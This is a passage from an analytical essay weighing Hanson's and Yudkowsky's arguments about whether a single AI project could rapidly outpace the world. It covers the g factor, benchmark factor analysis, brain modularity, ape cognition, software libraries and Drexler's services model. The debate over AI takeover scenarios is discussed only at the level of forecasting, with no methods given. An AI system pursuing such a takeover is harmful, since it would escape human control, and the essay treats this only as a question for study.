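Hanson did offer some evidence from the brain. In the *Age of Em* passage that Muehlhauser reproduced, he wrote that many distinct modules contribute to each task and that this explains the common IQ factor. His source was *Fractionating Human Intelligence* (2012), by Hampshire, Highfield, Parkin and Owen.

Hampshire and colleagues put twelve tests online, covering abilities such as digit memory, spatial rotation, planning and deductive reasoning, and more than 44,000 people took them. They also scanned the brains of 16 people doing the same tests. Within the regions that many demanding tasks activate, they found two networks, one more active in memory tasks and the other in reasoning tasks. The mix of networks each test used in the scanner resembled the mix of factors behind its online scores. They concluded that at least two independent components,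 each with its own network, could account for g, because most tests need some of each and so their scores correlate.

Haier, Karama and colleagues (2014), in *A comment on “Fractionating Intelligence” and the peer review process*, objected that Hampshire and colleagues had imposed the independence they claimed to find. Factors are like the axes of a map, and an analyst can rotate them without changing how well they describe the data. A test that loads 0.6 on memory and 0.6 on reasoning will, after a 45-degree rotation, load 0.85 on a general factor and zero on a second factor that contrasts memory with reasoning. Before rotation, the brain data contained a strong general factor, which Haier and colleagues thought might be as real as the two networks. They also complained that Hampshire and colleagues did not report the ages, sexes or range of ability of the 16 people scanned, three of whom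 did not fit the two-network model. Ashton, Lee and Visser (2014), in *Higher-order g versus blended variable models of mental ability*, likewise contrasted a model with a general factor above the narrower ones with a model in which tests each blend several abilities.

Hampshire and Owen (2014), in *RE*, replied that the brain's structure, unlike a table of test scores, can show which way the axes should point. Across tasks, the correlations in activity were as high as 0.9 between regions in the same network and near zero between networks. The general factor from the scans correlated only weakly (0.17) with the one from the online scores. Hampshire and Owen attributed the three exceptions to noise.

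The reply makes a good case that there are two networks, but a weaker one that g comes from them. A correlation across twelve tasks has to be near 0.6 to be statistically significant, so a result of 0.17 doesn't rule out much. Scans averaged over 16 people can show which tasks use which network, but not whether people who are strong in one network tend to be strong in the other. Hampshire and Owen accept that the capacities of separate networks could in principle be highly correlated. They argue that individual differences cannot come entirely from influences spread across the brain, so such influences could still contribute.

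Even if Hampshire and colleagues were right about everything, they would have found two broad networks rather than many distinct modules. If a project could raise most mental abilities by improving two networks, that would support Yudkowsky's position at least as well as Hanson's.

### What g can decide

The positive correlations rule out a mind whose abilities share no parts, don't influence one another and have no common causes. They do not show which of these connections exist. Hanson can fairly say that g does not prove there is a single thing to improve, but he can't use g as evidence for thousands of independent modules.

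There is also evidence against the idea that one general ability explains performance on all mental tests. Brain damage can impair spatial ability and leave verbal ability intact, or the reverse, which would be strange if both used a single mechanism. Kovacs and Conway also point to the *Flynn effect*, the rise in test scores over the twentieth century. Scores on some tests of abstract reasoning rose by as much as 15 IQ points per generation, while scores on vocabulary and mental arithmetic rose by 2 or 3 points in half a century. Supporters of g can reply that such changes affect only the narrower factors.

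Even if the mind has many modules, their abilities could share a common cause. Arthur Jensen, one of the best-known defenders of g, denied that it was a mental process and thought it might reflect a property that affects all mental processes, such as their speed. If all the brain's modules are made of similar tissue, better tissue could improve all of them. The evidence for any particular property is modest so far. Kovacs and Conway report that the quality of the brain's white matter, the wiring between regions, explains only about 10 per cent of the variance in g.

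The bigger limitation is that factor analysis detects only things that vary. Nobody can solve a puzzle about coloured triangles without seeing the colours, but colour vision won't show up as a factor if everyone taking the test has it. It would show up if the test-takers had varying degrees of colour blindness. Similarly, a learning mechanism that every healthy human brain has to about the same degree would contribute almost nothing to g, however much human intelligence depended on it. Chimpanzees or computers might lack it altogether. Believers in a local explosion expect somebody to discover this kind of mechanism, but studies of the differences between people can't show whether it exists.

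### Factor analysis of AI models

Researchers now apply the same methods to AI by treating each model as a person taking a battery of tests and each benchmark as one of the tests. They make a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, calculate the correlations between the columns, and extract the factors or components. To estimate how many reflect more than chance, they can compare them with the components of random data of the same size.

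Early studies found different numbers of factors. Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Ilić and Gignac (2024) used 591 models and 12 tests, and found a strong general factor and a narrower one for knowledge, reading and writing. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found that a few dimensions were enough to describe the scores of about a hundred public models. The choice of models matters because many public models are variants of the same few originals, so they are more like several large families than a random sample of people.

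*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, published in late 2025 by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, covers newer models. It includes benchmarks created since 2023 and models with scores on at least eight of them. The first component explained about half the variance. The benchmarks that made up most of it all had positive weights of similar size, from 0.30 for a set of graduate-level science questions to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, with coding tests and games in between.

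The second component was only borderline when compared with random data. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers, doing simulated office work and building factories in the game Factorio, but relatively poor at understanding video and at advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The lowest five included both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o mini, so the component has little to do with overall ability.

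Most models lack scores on most benchmarks, so Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from those of the five most similar models. This may exaggerate the general component, because it assumes that models with similar scores on some benchmarks will have similar scores on others, which is part of what the analysis was meant to test.

Epoch AI also combines benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. It fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark to show the score expected from a model at any point on the index. Where the curve is steep, a small rise in the index takes models from failing most questions to passing most of them. The index can compare an old model with a new one even if no single test suits both. But its existence is weak evidence of a common cause, because Thomson's imaginary people, with their thousand independent modules, could have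 such an index too.

### Shared compute and data

Scores on AI benchmarks correlate more strongly than scores on most human tests. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. On Thomson's model, a correlation of 0.68 would mean that each benchmark used about two-thirds of all the modules in a language model.

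A simpler explanation is that the models come from different years. Among children aged four to twelve, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Newer AI models likewise tend to be trained with more computing power, more data and better methods. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a long period will show higher correlations because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

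The effect can be large. Suppose a model's ability on each benchmark is the sum of two parts, its general level of development and a part unique to that benchmark. If the first part has a variance of 2 and the second a variance of 1, any two benchmarks correlate at 2/(2 + 1), or 0.67. If we include only models from half the range of development, the variance of the first part falls by three quarters, to 0.5, and the correlation drops to 0.33, even though the models work the same way as before.

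Including time in the analysis should therefore help. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, does this for 14 benchmarks and 39 models released from 2019 to 2025, and connects the resulting factor to Spearman's. Separating a general ability from general progress would also require comparing models with similar amounts of training to see whether those that were unusually good at one thing were still unusually good at others.

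The early studies suggest that scale is at least a large part of the common cause. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) scored higher on the general factor, with diminishing returns. Ruan and colleagues found that families of models differ mainly in how efficiently they turn training compute into capability. If compute is the common cause, the general factor poses no problem for Hanson's argument, because rival projects can buy compute too.

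Developers' spending could produce the same correlations without any general ability. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which scores would rise together. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it gets better results on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but customers want models that can do everything, so developers pay for all of that work at once.

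The history of AI has examples that resemble each world. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict ordinary web text and, with no special effort, overtook specialised programs at many language tasks. Epoch AI thinks the Claude component is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and computer use and its models did not also become outstanding at mathematics. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training material for particular industries stronger evidence, though such training might turn out to generalise well.

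Hanson's argument depends on something close to the contingent world. Epoch AI suggests finding out which world is closer to the real one by testing models on an unusual ability they have not trained on, to see whether it follows the general component. But outsiders rarely know what a model has trained on, so it is hard for them to be sure that a task is new to it.

### Uneven profiles

AI models are much better at some tasks than others, even though their scores on different benchmarks are highly correlated. People in the field often describe AI ability as *jagged*, meaning that a system can be far above human level at one task and far below it at another that seems no harder.

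The two findings are compatible because the correlation depends only on how the models compare with each other, not with people. Suppose three models score 90, 80 and 70 per cent on a mathematics test and 9, 8 and 7 per cent on a test of household chores, while people score 50 per cent on the first and 99 per cent on the second. The two tests correlate perfectly across the models, and a single factor explains all the variance, even though every model is better than people at mathematics and far worse at chores.

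A weakness that all the models share equally doesn't show up in the analysis, which measures only differences between them. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage in Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, so that ability contributes nothing to the difference between them. Tests that are trivial for people but hard for models are also difficult to place on a single scale like Epoch AI's, because the order of difficulty has to be the same for all test-takers.

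A high score on a general factor is limited evidence for a local explosion. The factor ranks AI systems against each other, but a project that takes over the world also has to outdo people, including at jobs where every AI system has the same weakness.

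## What a module is and how modular the brain is

Test scores can't show how many parts a brain has or what each part does. Hanson's blog post *Irreducible Detail*, written soon after his post on foom, described the brain's many modules as powerful but not fully general. He thought they often work well in our universe but would not in every possible one.

Neuroscientists have plenty of evidence that brains contain specialised parts. Whether that evidence supports Hanson depends on which of at least four meanings of "module" we use.

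### Four meanings of "module"

The philosopher Jerry Fodor popularised the term *module* in 1983. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* lists nine features of the systems he meant. Among other things, they deal with one kind of information, work fast, run whether or not the person wants them to, and have a fixed place in the brain. They also have *informational encapsulation*, which means they can't use information held elsewhere in the mind. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. Measuring the lines doesn't remove the illusion, so the knowledge that they are equal evidently doesn't reach the part of the visual system that judges length.

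Fodor thought perception and language work like this but reasoning doesn't, because anything a person knows might help solve a problem. On his view, the mind has a few sealed-off systems that supply information to a general reasoner. This gives Hanson's argument little support, because innovation depends heavily on reasoning.

Evolutionary psychologists use a looser definition. *Modularity in cognition* (Barrett and Kurzban, 2006) defines a module by its functional specialisation and drops Fodor's requirements that it be automatic and encapsulated. A mechanism that natural selection shaped for recognising faces is a module in this sense even if it is slow and draws on other knowledge. *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence* (Cosmides and Tooby, 2002) argues that people have evolved circuits for language, friendship, status, number, aggression and hundreds of other functions.

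Cosmides and Tooby call the skill of such a circuit *dedicated intelligence*. For example, a desert ant that has wandered far in search of food can combine the directions and distances it has travelled and walk straight home. But dedicated intelligence works only on the problems a circuit evolved to solve. Solving new ones takes *improvisational intelligence*. They agree that people have it, but are deeply puzzled by how evolution could have produced it.

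They suggest that evolution bundled more and more dedicated circuits together, which is close to Hanson's picture. But they think it also had to add an elaborate system to regulate how the circuits exchange information that is true only at certain times or places. This system is part of the architecture, so they give architecture a bigger role than Hanson does.

A part of the brain can also become specialised by learning. It may start out suited to many jobs and take on one because of the information it happens to receive.

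Hanson's argument depends on a fourth kind of module, one that somebody can improve with little change to the others. Specialised parts of a brain can share a learning process or a type of neuron. A change to what they share could then improve them all, even if damage to one part would remove only one ability. Evidence that a brain has modules in any of the first three senses therefore doesn't show that it has Hanson's kind.

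### Evidence from brain damage

Brain damage can remove very specific abilities. *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians*, an introduction written in response to the 2011 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, describes some standard cases. Damage to the back of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, can blind a person whose eyes are healthy. The neurologist Oliver Sacks had a patient who described a glove as a continuous surface with five "outpouchings" but could not say what it was. Damage to Broca's area makes it hard to speak, though people still seem to understand speech. After damage to Wernicke's area, people may speak fluently and grammatically but make no sense.

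A pair of opposite losses like these is called a *double dissociation*. It is better evidence than a single loss, which might only mean that the task that suffers first is harder. The areas are also in roughly the same places in different people, which suggests that genes help determine the layout.

However, a selective loss doesn't show that the missing ability had an evolved circuit of its own. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and until recently most people could not read, so there has been little time for a reading circuit to evolve. Yet literate people have a patch of cortex on the underside of the left hemisphere, the *visual word form area*, that responds strongly to written words. Some people with damage there can still speak and write but can't read what they have just written.

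Dehaene and colleagues (2010) scanned 63 adults for *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*. Ten could not read, 22 had learned as adults and 31 as children. The better people read, the more strongly this area responded to writing, even if they had learned as adults. Its response to faces was slightly weaker in good readers, possibly because reading had taken over some of the space used for recognizing faces.

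Genes still seem to influence where the reading area ends up. Saygin and colleagues (2016), in *Connectivity Precedes Function in the Development of the Visual Word Form Area*, scanned children at age five, before they could read, and again at eight. The connections in each child's brain at five predicted where the reading area would be at eight. So learning can produce a specialised region, but inherited wiring makes some places more suitable than others.

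The effect of damaging a part is also a poor guide to how much improving it would help. A burst tyre stops a car, but better tyres add little to its top speed. A lesion shows that a task depends on a brain region, whereas Hanson's argument is about how much the whole system would gain from improving that region.

### The multiple-demand network

Some brain regions are active during almost any difficult task. John Duncan, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, calls them the *multiple-demand network*. They lie mainly in the frontal lobes and the parietal lobes behind them. *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* notes that tests of working memory, self-restraint, attention switching and many other abilities activate them. In the corresponding regions of monkeys' brains, neurons respond to whatever information the current step of a task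 requires, according to *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*. Duncan thinks the network assembles the content each step needs. If he is right, the network would be a physical basis for the executive processes that Kovacs and Conway use to explain correlated test scores.

Scans show which regions are active but not which ones a task needs, so researchers have also studied people with brain damage. They focus on *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve new problems when earlier learning is little help. Woolgar, Parr and colleagues (2010), in *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage*, tested 80 patients and found that only damage inside the network predicted a loss of fluid intelligence.

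Some language regions lie right beside the network, so damage to them could have caused the loss. Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues checked this with the same 80 patients in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*. They mapped the multiple-demand network by scanning 63 healthy people as they remembered either four or eight locations on a grid. For the language regions, they scanned 220 people as they read sentences or lists of made-up words. They then worked out how much of each patient's damage probably fell in each system. To estimate the loss of fluid intelligence, they compared each patient's score on two sets of puzzles with the score expected from the patient's age and earlier IQ.

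Patients with more damage to the multiple-demand network lost more fluid intelligence (a correlation of −0.30), while damage to the language system made no detectable difference (0.04). In a test of verbal fluency, in which patients listed words beginning with a given letter, damage to the language system predicted worse scores after allowing for fluid intelligence (−0.28), and damage to the network did not. This is a double dissociation between a specialised system and one that many tasks use. But damage to the network accounts for only about 9 per cent of the variation in loss between patients, and the rest came from other causes or errors of measurement.

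*Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues, 2022), a larger study with conflicting results, compared 227 patients with 165 healthy people on a test of visual puzzles. Only patients with frontal damage did worse, especially if it was on the right, and damage to the multiple-demand network made no difference. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because Cipolotti and colleagues measured the percentage of each lesion that lay inside the network. A tiny lesion entirely inside it would count as 100 per cent, while a huge one half inside would count as 50 per cent, despite destroying far more of the network. The comparison is also weak because only 23 of the patients with scans had no damage to the network. But patients with damage further back scored normally, which is still a problem for Duncan because part of his network is in the parietal lobes.

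*Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping* (2010) examined 241 patients and found that damage to a limited set of frontal and parietal regions and the connections between them predicted lower scores on the g factor. The studies differ on the exact regions, but all link general problem solving to a fairly small part of the brain.

Like Kovacs and Conway's theory, this is awkward for Hanson because improving this one network might help with nearly every hard task. But the network can't do much alone. *Evolution of Domain-Generality* argues that general mechanisms exist, but describes them as solving new problems by manipulating information from specialised modules. An engineer who improved only the general mechanism would still be limited by the quality of that information.

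Practical competence also depends on more than fluid intelligence. *Binet's Error* discusses the old puzzle that frontal lobe damage often leaves a patient's IQ unaffected. Duncan attributes this to IQ tests partly measuring knowledge the patient acquired before the injury. *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions* (Smith, Pinasco and colleagues, 2022) notes that loss of fluid intelligence predicts patients' difficulties with several standard laboratory tasks but not with a task more like everyday life. Innovation probably resembles everyday life more than a set of puzzles.

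### One learning process for the whole cortex

In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle pointed out that the cortex has a similar layered structure almost everywhere. He proposed that all of it performs the same basic operation and that regions do different jobs mainly because they have different connections. The AI writer Jacob Cannell developed this idea in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), contrasting it with Cosmides and Tooby's view. He thinks people learn all their significant mental skills and inherit only the machinery for learning and reward, a rough initial layout, and a small library of simple circuits.

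Experiments on ferrets are some of the best evidence for this view. *Visual Behaviour Mediated by Retinal Projections Directed to the Auditory Pathway* (von Melchner, Pallas and Sur, 2000) describes an operation on newborn ferrets that made nerve fibres from the eyes grow into the hearing pathway on one side of the brain. Once the ferrets had grown up, the researchers trained them to go to one spout for a reward when they saw a light and to another when they heard a sound. During training, the light appeared only where the normal side of the brain would process it. The researchers then moved the light to where only the rewired side would process it, and the ferrets went to the spout for light. They treated the signal as something seen, although it reached the brain through the hearing pathway.

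In a companion study, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) found that the rewired hearing cortex had developed cells that respond to lines at particular angles, as visual cortex does. But the rewired ferrets could not see fine detail as well as normal ferrets. Cannell thinks the crude surgery might explain this, but visual cortex may also have some inherited advantage for vision. Both regions normally process sensory input, so the result provides little evidence about whether any piece of cortex could learn to plan or to use language.

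Some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. Cannell cites brain scans by Thaler and colleagues (2011), which showed that they process the echoes largely in cortex that sighted people use for vision. These blind people could hardly have inherited a circuit for this, and they must learn to coordinate their clicking, hearing and movement.

Cannell also argues that the genome is too small to describe an adult brain. Genes could specify every connection in a brain of a thousand neurons, but a human brain has about 100 trillion connections. In the debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky reproduce, Yudkowsky put the genome at 750 megabytes and said at least 90 per cent of it was probably junk. Even if we count the junk, the genome has only about one bit for every 17,000 connections, so genes can't specify the connections one by one.

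But this doesn't rule out thousands of inherited modules. If 75 megabytes of the genome are useful and only a tenth of that concerns the brain, 3,000 modules could have 2,500 bytes each, about as much information as a page of text. A page can't describe a finished module, but it might be enough to give a brain region a head start on a particular job.

A middle position is also possible. *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians* describes a neuron that responded to different photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to drawings of her, and to her written name. Nobody is born with a neuron for Halle Berry, but such neurons occur only in certain regions, so those regions probably have special wiring for learning about particular people and things. Cannell himself describes several brain structures with their own designs, including the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and the basal ganglia,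 which he compares to a computer's central processor.

If Cannell is even roughly right, an adult brain may have many specialised parts, as Hanson claims, but a better learning process could improve most of them at once, which Hanson denies. Each part would still need suitable experience, which the learning process doesn't supply, just as a child with an excellent capacity for language still has to hear language to learn it.

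Yudkowsky has pointed out that people design cars even though no brain region evolved for designing cars. Hanson's best reply is that an engineer can combine modules that evolved for other purposes, such as judging shapes and making plans. He has compared the brain to a single-celled organism, which can live in many environments because it makes a large library of enzymes that work together in many ways. On this view, people are versatile because they have many tools and some simple ways of searching for useful combinations. Hanson can add that no engineer ever designed a modern car alone, because every engineer relied on the discoveries of thousands of others.

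That explains versatility without an all-purpose reasoner, but the search for useful combinations is itself a general process. A faster or better search would help with any task that needs a new combination, including designing cars. So Hanson also has to show that the search can't be improved much, or that the supply of good tools limits performance much more than the search does.

Evolution provides a more direct test of whether brain parts can improve separately. *Linked Regularities in the Development and Evolution of Mammalian Brains* (Finlay and Darlington, 1995) compared 131 species of primates, bats and insect-eating mammals. It found that the size of the whole brain predicted the sizes of most of its parts, with the main exception being the parts that process smell. This suggests that brain parts tend to grow together as species evolve. *Mosaic Evolution of Brain Structure in Mammals*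 (Barton and Harvey, 2000) found that particular systems had also grown independently of the rest. Evolution therefore seems able to change the size of both the whole brain and its separate parts, though size is only a rough measure of how well a part works.

### Humans and other apes

In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky used chimpanzees to argue that small changes in architecture can have enormous effects. Chimpanzees have almost the same brain areas as people, though some are smaller, and he thought the roughly five million years since the two lineages separated were too short for complex new machinery to evolve. Chimpanzees also know things that most people don't, such as how to draw ants out of a nest with a stick, but such knowledge doesn't let them outdo us in any branch of science. Yudkowsky concluded that a system without the right architecture can't compete, whatever content it has.

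Hanson thought the crucial difference was that people could pass on what they learned, so knowledge accumulated across generations and not only in genes. He doubted that chimpanzees lag far behind in thinking ability, and suggested that they mostly lack social skills and could do many jobs if they were willing to follow instructions. He also argued that if a group of people with somewhat better brains had to live isolated in a forest, the rest of humanity would still outcompete them because it has so much more accumulated knowledge.

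Yudkowsky replied that researchers had raised apes among people, and mentioned Kanzi, a bonobo who picked up symbols as an infant while researchers were trying to teach his adoptive mother. Bonobos are close relatives of chimpanzees. Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues (1993), in *Language Comprehension in Ape and Child*, gave Kanzi 660 spoken requests, many of them too strange for him to have learned the response by rote. He carried out 72 per cent correctly, compared with 66 per cent for a two-year-old girl. Human company clearly helped him, which fits Hanson's emphasis on culture. But culture can't be the whole explanation, because Kanzi never went far beyond this level, as the girl soon would.

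Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The physical tests covered space, quantity and cause and effect, and the social ones covered learning from others, communication, and understanding what others want. The children and the chimpanzees got about 68 per cent of the physical tests right, and the orangutans 59 per cent. On the social tests, the children scored about 74 per cent and each ape species scored about 35 per cent.

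This result fits Hanson's view. If people had a much better general problem solver by age two, the children should have done better on the physical tests as well. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans evolved special skills for taking part in a culture, and that these skills help children acquire everything else.

The comparison wasn't entirely fair to the apes. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2019) objected in *The Mismeasure of Ape Social Cognition* that such studies compare children from ordinary homes with apes raised in institutions, and then credit evolution with the difference. The experimenters were also human, so only the children were communicating with their own species. These problems affect the social tests most, so the size of the social gap is less certain than the similarity on the physical tests.

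The children's age matters too. Wobber, Herrmann and colleagues (2014), in *Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes*, tested 48 children aged two to four and 42 chimpanzees and bonobos of the same ages. At two, the children were ahead only on the social tests. By four they were ahead on the physical tests too, while the apes' physical scores had stayed about the same. Hanson could attribute this to two more years of learning from other people, and Yudkowsky to a general ability that was still maturing at two. The results fit both explanations, and nobody can raise children without culture to test which is right.

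In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012), Dean, Kendal and colleagues studied how knowledge accumulates by giving groups of children and chimpanzees a puzzle box with three stages, each harder than the one before and with a better reward. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the last stage. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. The children taught and copied each other and shared their rewards, while the chimpanzees did almost none of this. The children who received the most help got furthest.

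Brain size might be another part of the answer. The human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, and *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) reports that it has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. If enlarging an existing design made the difference, evolution didn't need to improve thousands of modules one by one. That would count against Hanson's account of the brain, but not necessarily against his view of AI projects. The nearest equivalent for an AI is more computing power, which rivals can also buy.

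Hanson and Yudkowsky are closer on this question than they sounded in the debate. If architecture includes the way a system learns, a new ability to learn from others is a change in architecture, even if most of its benefits come from the content that builds up afterwards. Hanson accepted that something important changed between chimpanzees and humans, and asked how many more such changes there could be. He thought one project would need many such changes to overtake the world, while Yudkowsky thought one or two might be enough.

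## Software libraries compared with brains and trained networks

Hanson's other example of a system made of modules is software, which is easier to study than the brain because people wrote it and know how the parts fit together. A *software library* is a collection of ready-made routines that other programs can use. A programmer who wants to alphabetize a list of names rarely writes her own sorting procedure. She passes the list to a library routine, which returns it sorted.

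A programmer who calls a library routine needs to know only its *interface*, meaning what goes in and what comes out. The library's developers can replace a slow sorting method with a fast one, and every program that calls the routine speeds up without its own programmer doing any work. Hanson's argument depends on modules of this kind.

Most libraries also rely on other libraries, which programmers call *dependencies*. In March 2016 a programmer withdrew left-pad, an eleven-line routine that adds spaces or zeros to the front of a piece of text. Thousands of projects then failed to build. Many of their developers had never heard of left-pad, but they used a library that used another library that used it.

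Interfaces can also fail in less visible ways. A calendar routine might treat every day as 24 hours long. It will work for years and then give wrong answers to a user in a country where the clocks go forward in spring.

Hanson thinks this fragility matters a lot. In his view, much of software innovation consists of writing modules that closely resemble old ones but work in a slightly different context. Programmers try to avoid this repetition through *abstraction*, writing one routine general enough to cover many cases. But they have to work out which differences between the cases matter, and Hanson says this is usually hard. If he is right, a library's value lies mostly in its many parts that each suit a particular context, and no single good idea can improve them all.

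Some parts of a library matter far more than others, though. Almost every program passes through a compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, so a better compiler speeds up nearly every program. In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting estimated that about 36 years of compiler research had made programs roughly four times as fast, a doubling every 18 years. Hardware speed was then doubling about every 18 months. The estimate fits Hanson's view that hardware drives most progress in software, although it covers only how fast programs run, not what they can do.

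The analogy also leaves out the programmer. A library does nothing until somebody decides which routines to call and in what order, and that person's intelligence is not part of the library. A brain or an AI system has to make these decisions itself. So even if minds resemble libraries in most respects, they also need the ability to choose and order routines, and that ability could be the best thing to improve.

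### A model of linked parts

A change that stays behind an interface can't disrupt the rest of a program. In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009; final version 2011) built a mathematical model of what happens when changes do spread. They wanted to explain why the costs of many technologies follow a similar curve, in which the cost of a unit typically falls by about 20 per cent each time the total number ever produced doubles.

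In the model, a technology has n components, and their costs add up to the cost of the whole. A change to one component affects d components, counting itself. Inventors then repeat four steps:

1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find the d components that a change to it would affect.
3. Draw a new cost at random for each of them.
4. Keep the new versions if their combined cost is lower than before, and otherwise discard them all.

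The simplest case has one component, with new costs spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the current cost is c, a random draw beats it with probability c, and a successful draw cuts the cost in half on average. The expected change per attempt is therefore

dc/dt = −c × c/2 = −c²/2

and in the long run c falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of attempts. Each success removes about the same proportion of the cost, but successes become rarer as the cost falls.

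Links between components make success rarer still, because the new versions together must cost less than the old ones combined. Suppose every component already costs a tenth of its possible maximum. A random change succeeds one time in 10 if it affects a single component, one time in 50 if it affects two, and about one time in 940 if it affects four.

In general, McNerney and colleagues found that

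c ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

where γ measures how hard it is to find a better version of a single component. The table shows what this means when γ is 1.

| Components affected by each change (d) | Fall in cost when attempts double | Attempts needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 times as many |
| 3 | 21% | 8 times as many |
| 10 | 7% | 1,024 times as many |

The number of components, n, does not appear in the exponent. A technology with a thousand independent parts needs about a thousand times as many attempts as one with a single part, but its costs then fall along the same curve, and a thousand teams can work on it at once. So even if a broadly able system needs thousands of modules, as Hanson stresses, the long-run rate of progress in this model depends on how interdependent the modules are, not on how many there are.

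Tangled designs support Hanson's argument in another way, because they make it hard for one project to get far ahead. Suppose two projects start level and learn nothing from each other, but one makes ten times as many attempts. Its costs end up 90 per cent lower than its rival's if each change affects one component, but only 21 per cent lower if each change affects ten.

But architecture also matters in this model. A redesign that halves d doubles the exponent for the whole technology, so one change would speed up progress on every part. McNerney and colleagues suggest that engineers could do this deliberately by reducing the connections between components. Hanson's third premise is that no architecture improves most modules at once. The redesign in this model leaves the modules as they are but makes all of them easier to improve, and that could matter just as much over time.

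Progress can also be uneven. In real designs, some components have more links than others. A component can improve when inventors work on it or on another component that affects it, and the easiest of these routes determines how fast it improves. Eventually the slowest component accounts for most of the cost. In simulations with seven components, costs fell steadily when four tied for slowest. When one was much slower than the rest, costs stayed almost flat for long periods and then dropped sharply. So a technology made of many parts can still advance in jumps, as can an AI system that is good at everything except one essential task.

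The model's biggest weakness here is that its inventors search blindly. McNerney and colleagues accept that an intelligent designer should do better by using knowledge of science and earlier designs. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) similarly objects that this family of models ignores the exchange between science and technology. Yudkowsky expects an AI to be a far better designer than any person, which the model can represent only indirectly. McNerney and colleagues say that γ depends partly on how effective inventors are, so better inventors might lower it, and halving γ has the same effect on the exponent as halving d. They also proposed testing the model by comparing engineers' charts of real designs with those designs' cost histories, but did not carry out the test.

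### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, came closest to imagining advanced AI as a software library. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed a model called *Comprehensive AI Services*. In this model, many separate systems each perform a task, such as translating a document or planning a route, and some develop new services. If people could get a service for any task they wanted, the collection would have general intelligence even if no single system in it did. Drexler summarized this in a talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), as "Automated service development is general intelligence".

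AI research is a collection of tasks, so services can take it over bit by bit. Better services then speed up the development of others. This feedback resembles Good's intelligence explosion, except that no machine has to redesign itself. Peter McCluskey, a reviewer of the report, compared this with Drexler's change of mind about nanotechnology, from tiny self-copying robots to tiny factories. Drexler agrees with Hanson that progress need not happen inside one system, but he leaves open whether it will be fast.

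Drexler also separates learning a skill from using it. A thousand self-driving cars, for example, can send their experience to a central developer, which trains one improved driving system and copies it to all of them. Together they collect experience a thousand times as fast as a single car would, and the training cost per car is a thousandth as much. Drexler used this to argue against picturing AIs as individuals who learn like people. It is less helpful to Hanson, because the company with the most cars on the road collects the most experience and could use it to extend its lead.

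The report appeared when researchers were having great success with *end-to-end training*. They trained one network to go straight from raw input to final output, adjusting all of it to improve a single score, instead of building a system from parts with separate jobs. Drexler doubted that this would scale to a system that could do everything. He asked what input, internal design and score would suit one network that had to hold witty conversations, drive a car and do AI research. At the time, researchers had trouble transferring skills even between similar video games.

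He also thought that assembled systems would be more reliable. A network trained only on driving will have few examples of a child chasing a ball. A separate component trained on data about people from many sources, including playgrounds, would be able to predict this behavior and could also be useful in many other systems.

### Make or buy

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, drew the opposite lesson from recent history. Hanson's blog post *How Lumpy AI Services?* quoted him and other critics soon after Drexler's report came out. Shah pointed out that end-to-end training had beaten more structured methods in computer vision and language, and seemed to be doing so in robotics. He expected services to come first because structured systems usually need less computing power, but he thought a single general agent would do better at most tasks once somebody could build one.

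In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, admired the report but doubted many of its conclusions. Hanson quoted objections by Ngo alongside Shah's, and they match Shah's view. Ngo argued that many complex tasks don't divide neatly into subtasks, and that if many services need similar abilities, it is wasteful to rebuild them in each one. He also argued that combining services to do something new takes a broad understanding of the world, which in the library analogy comes from the programmer.

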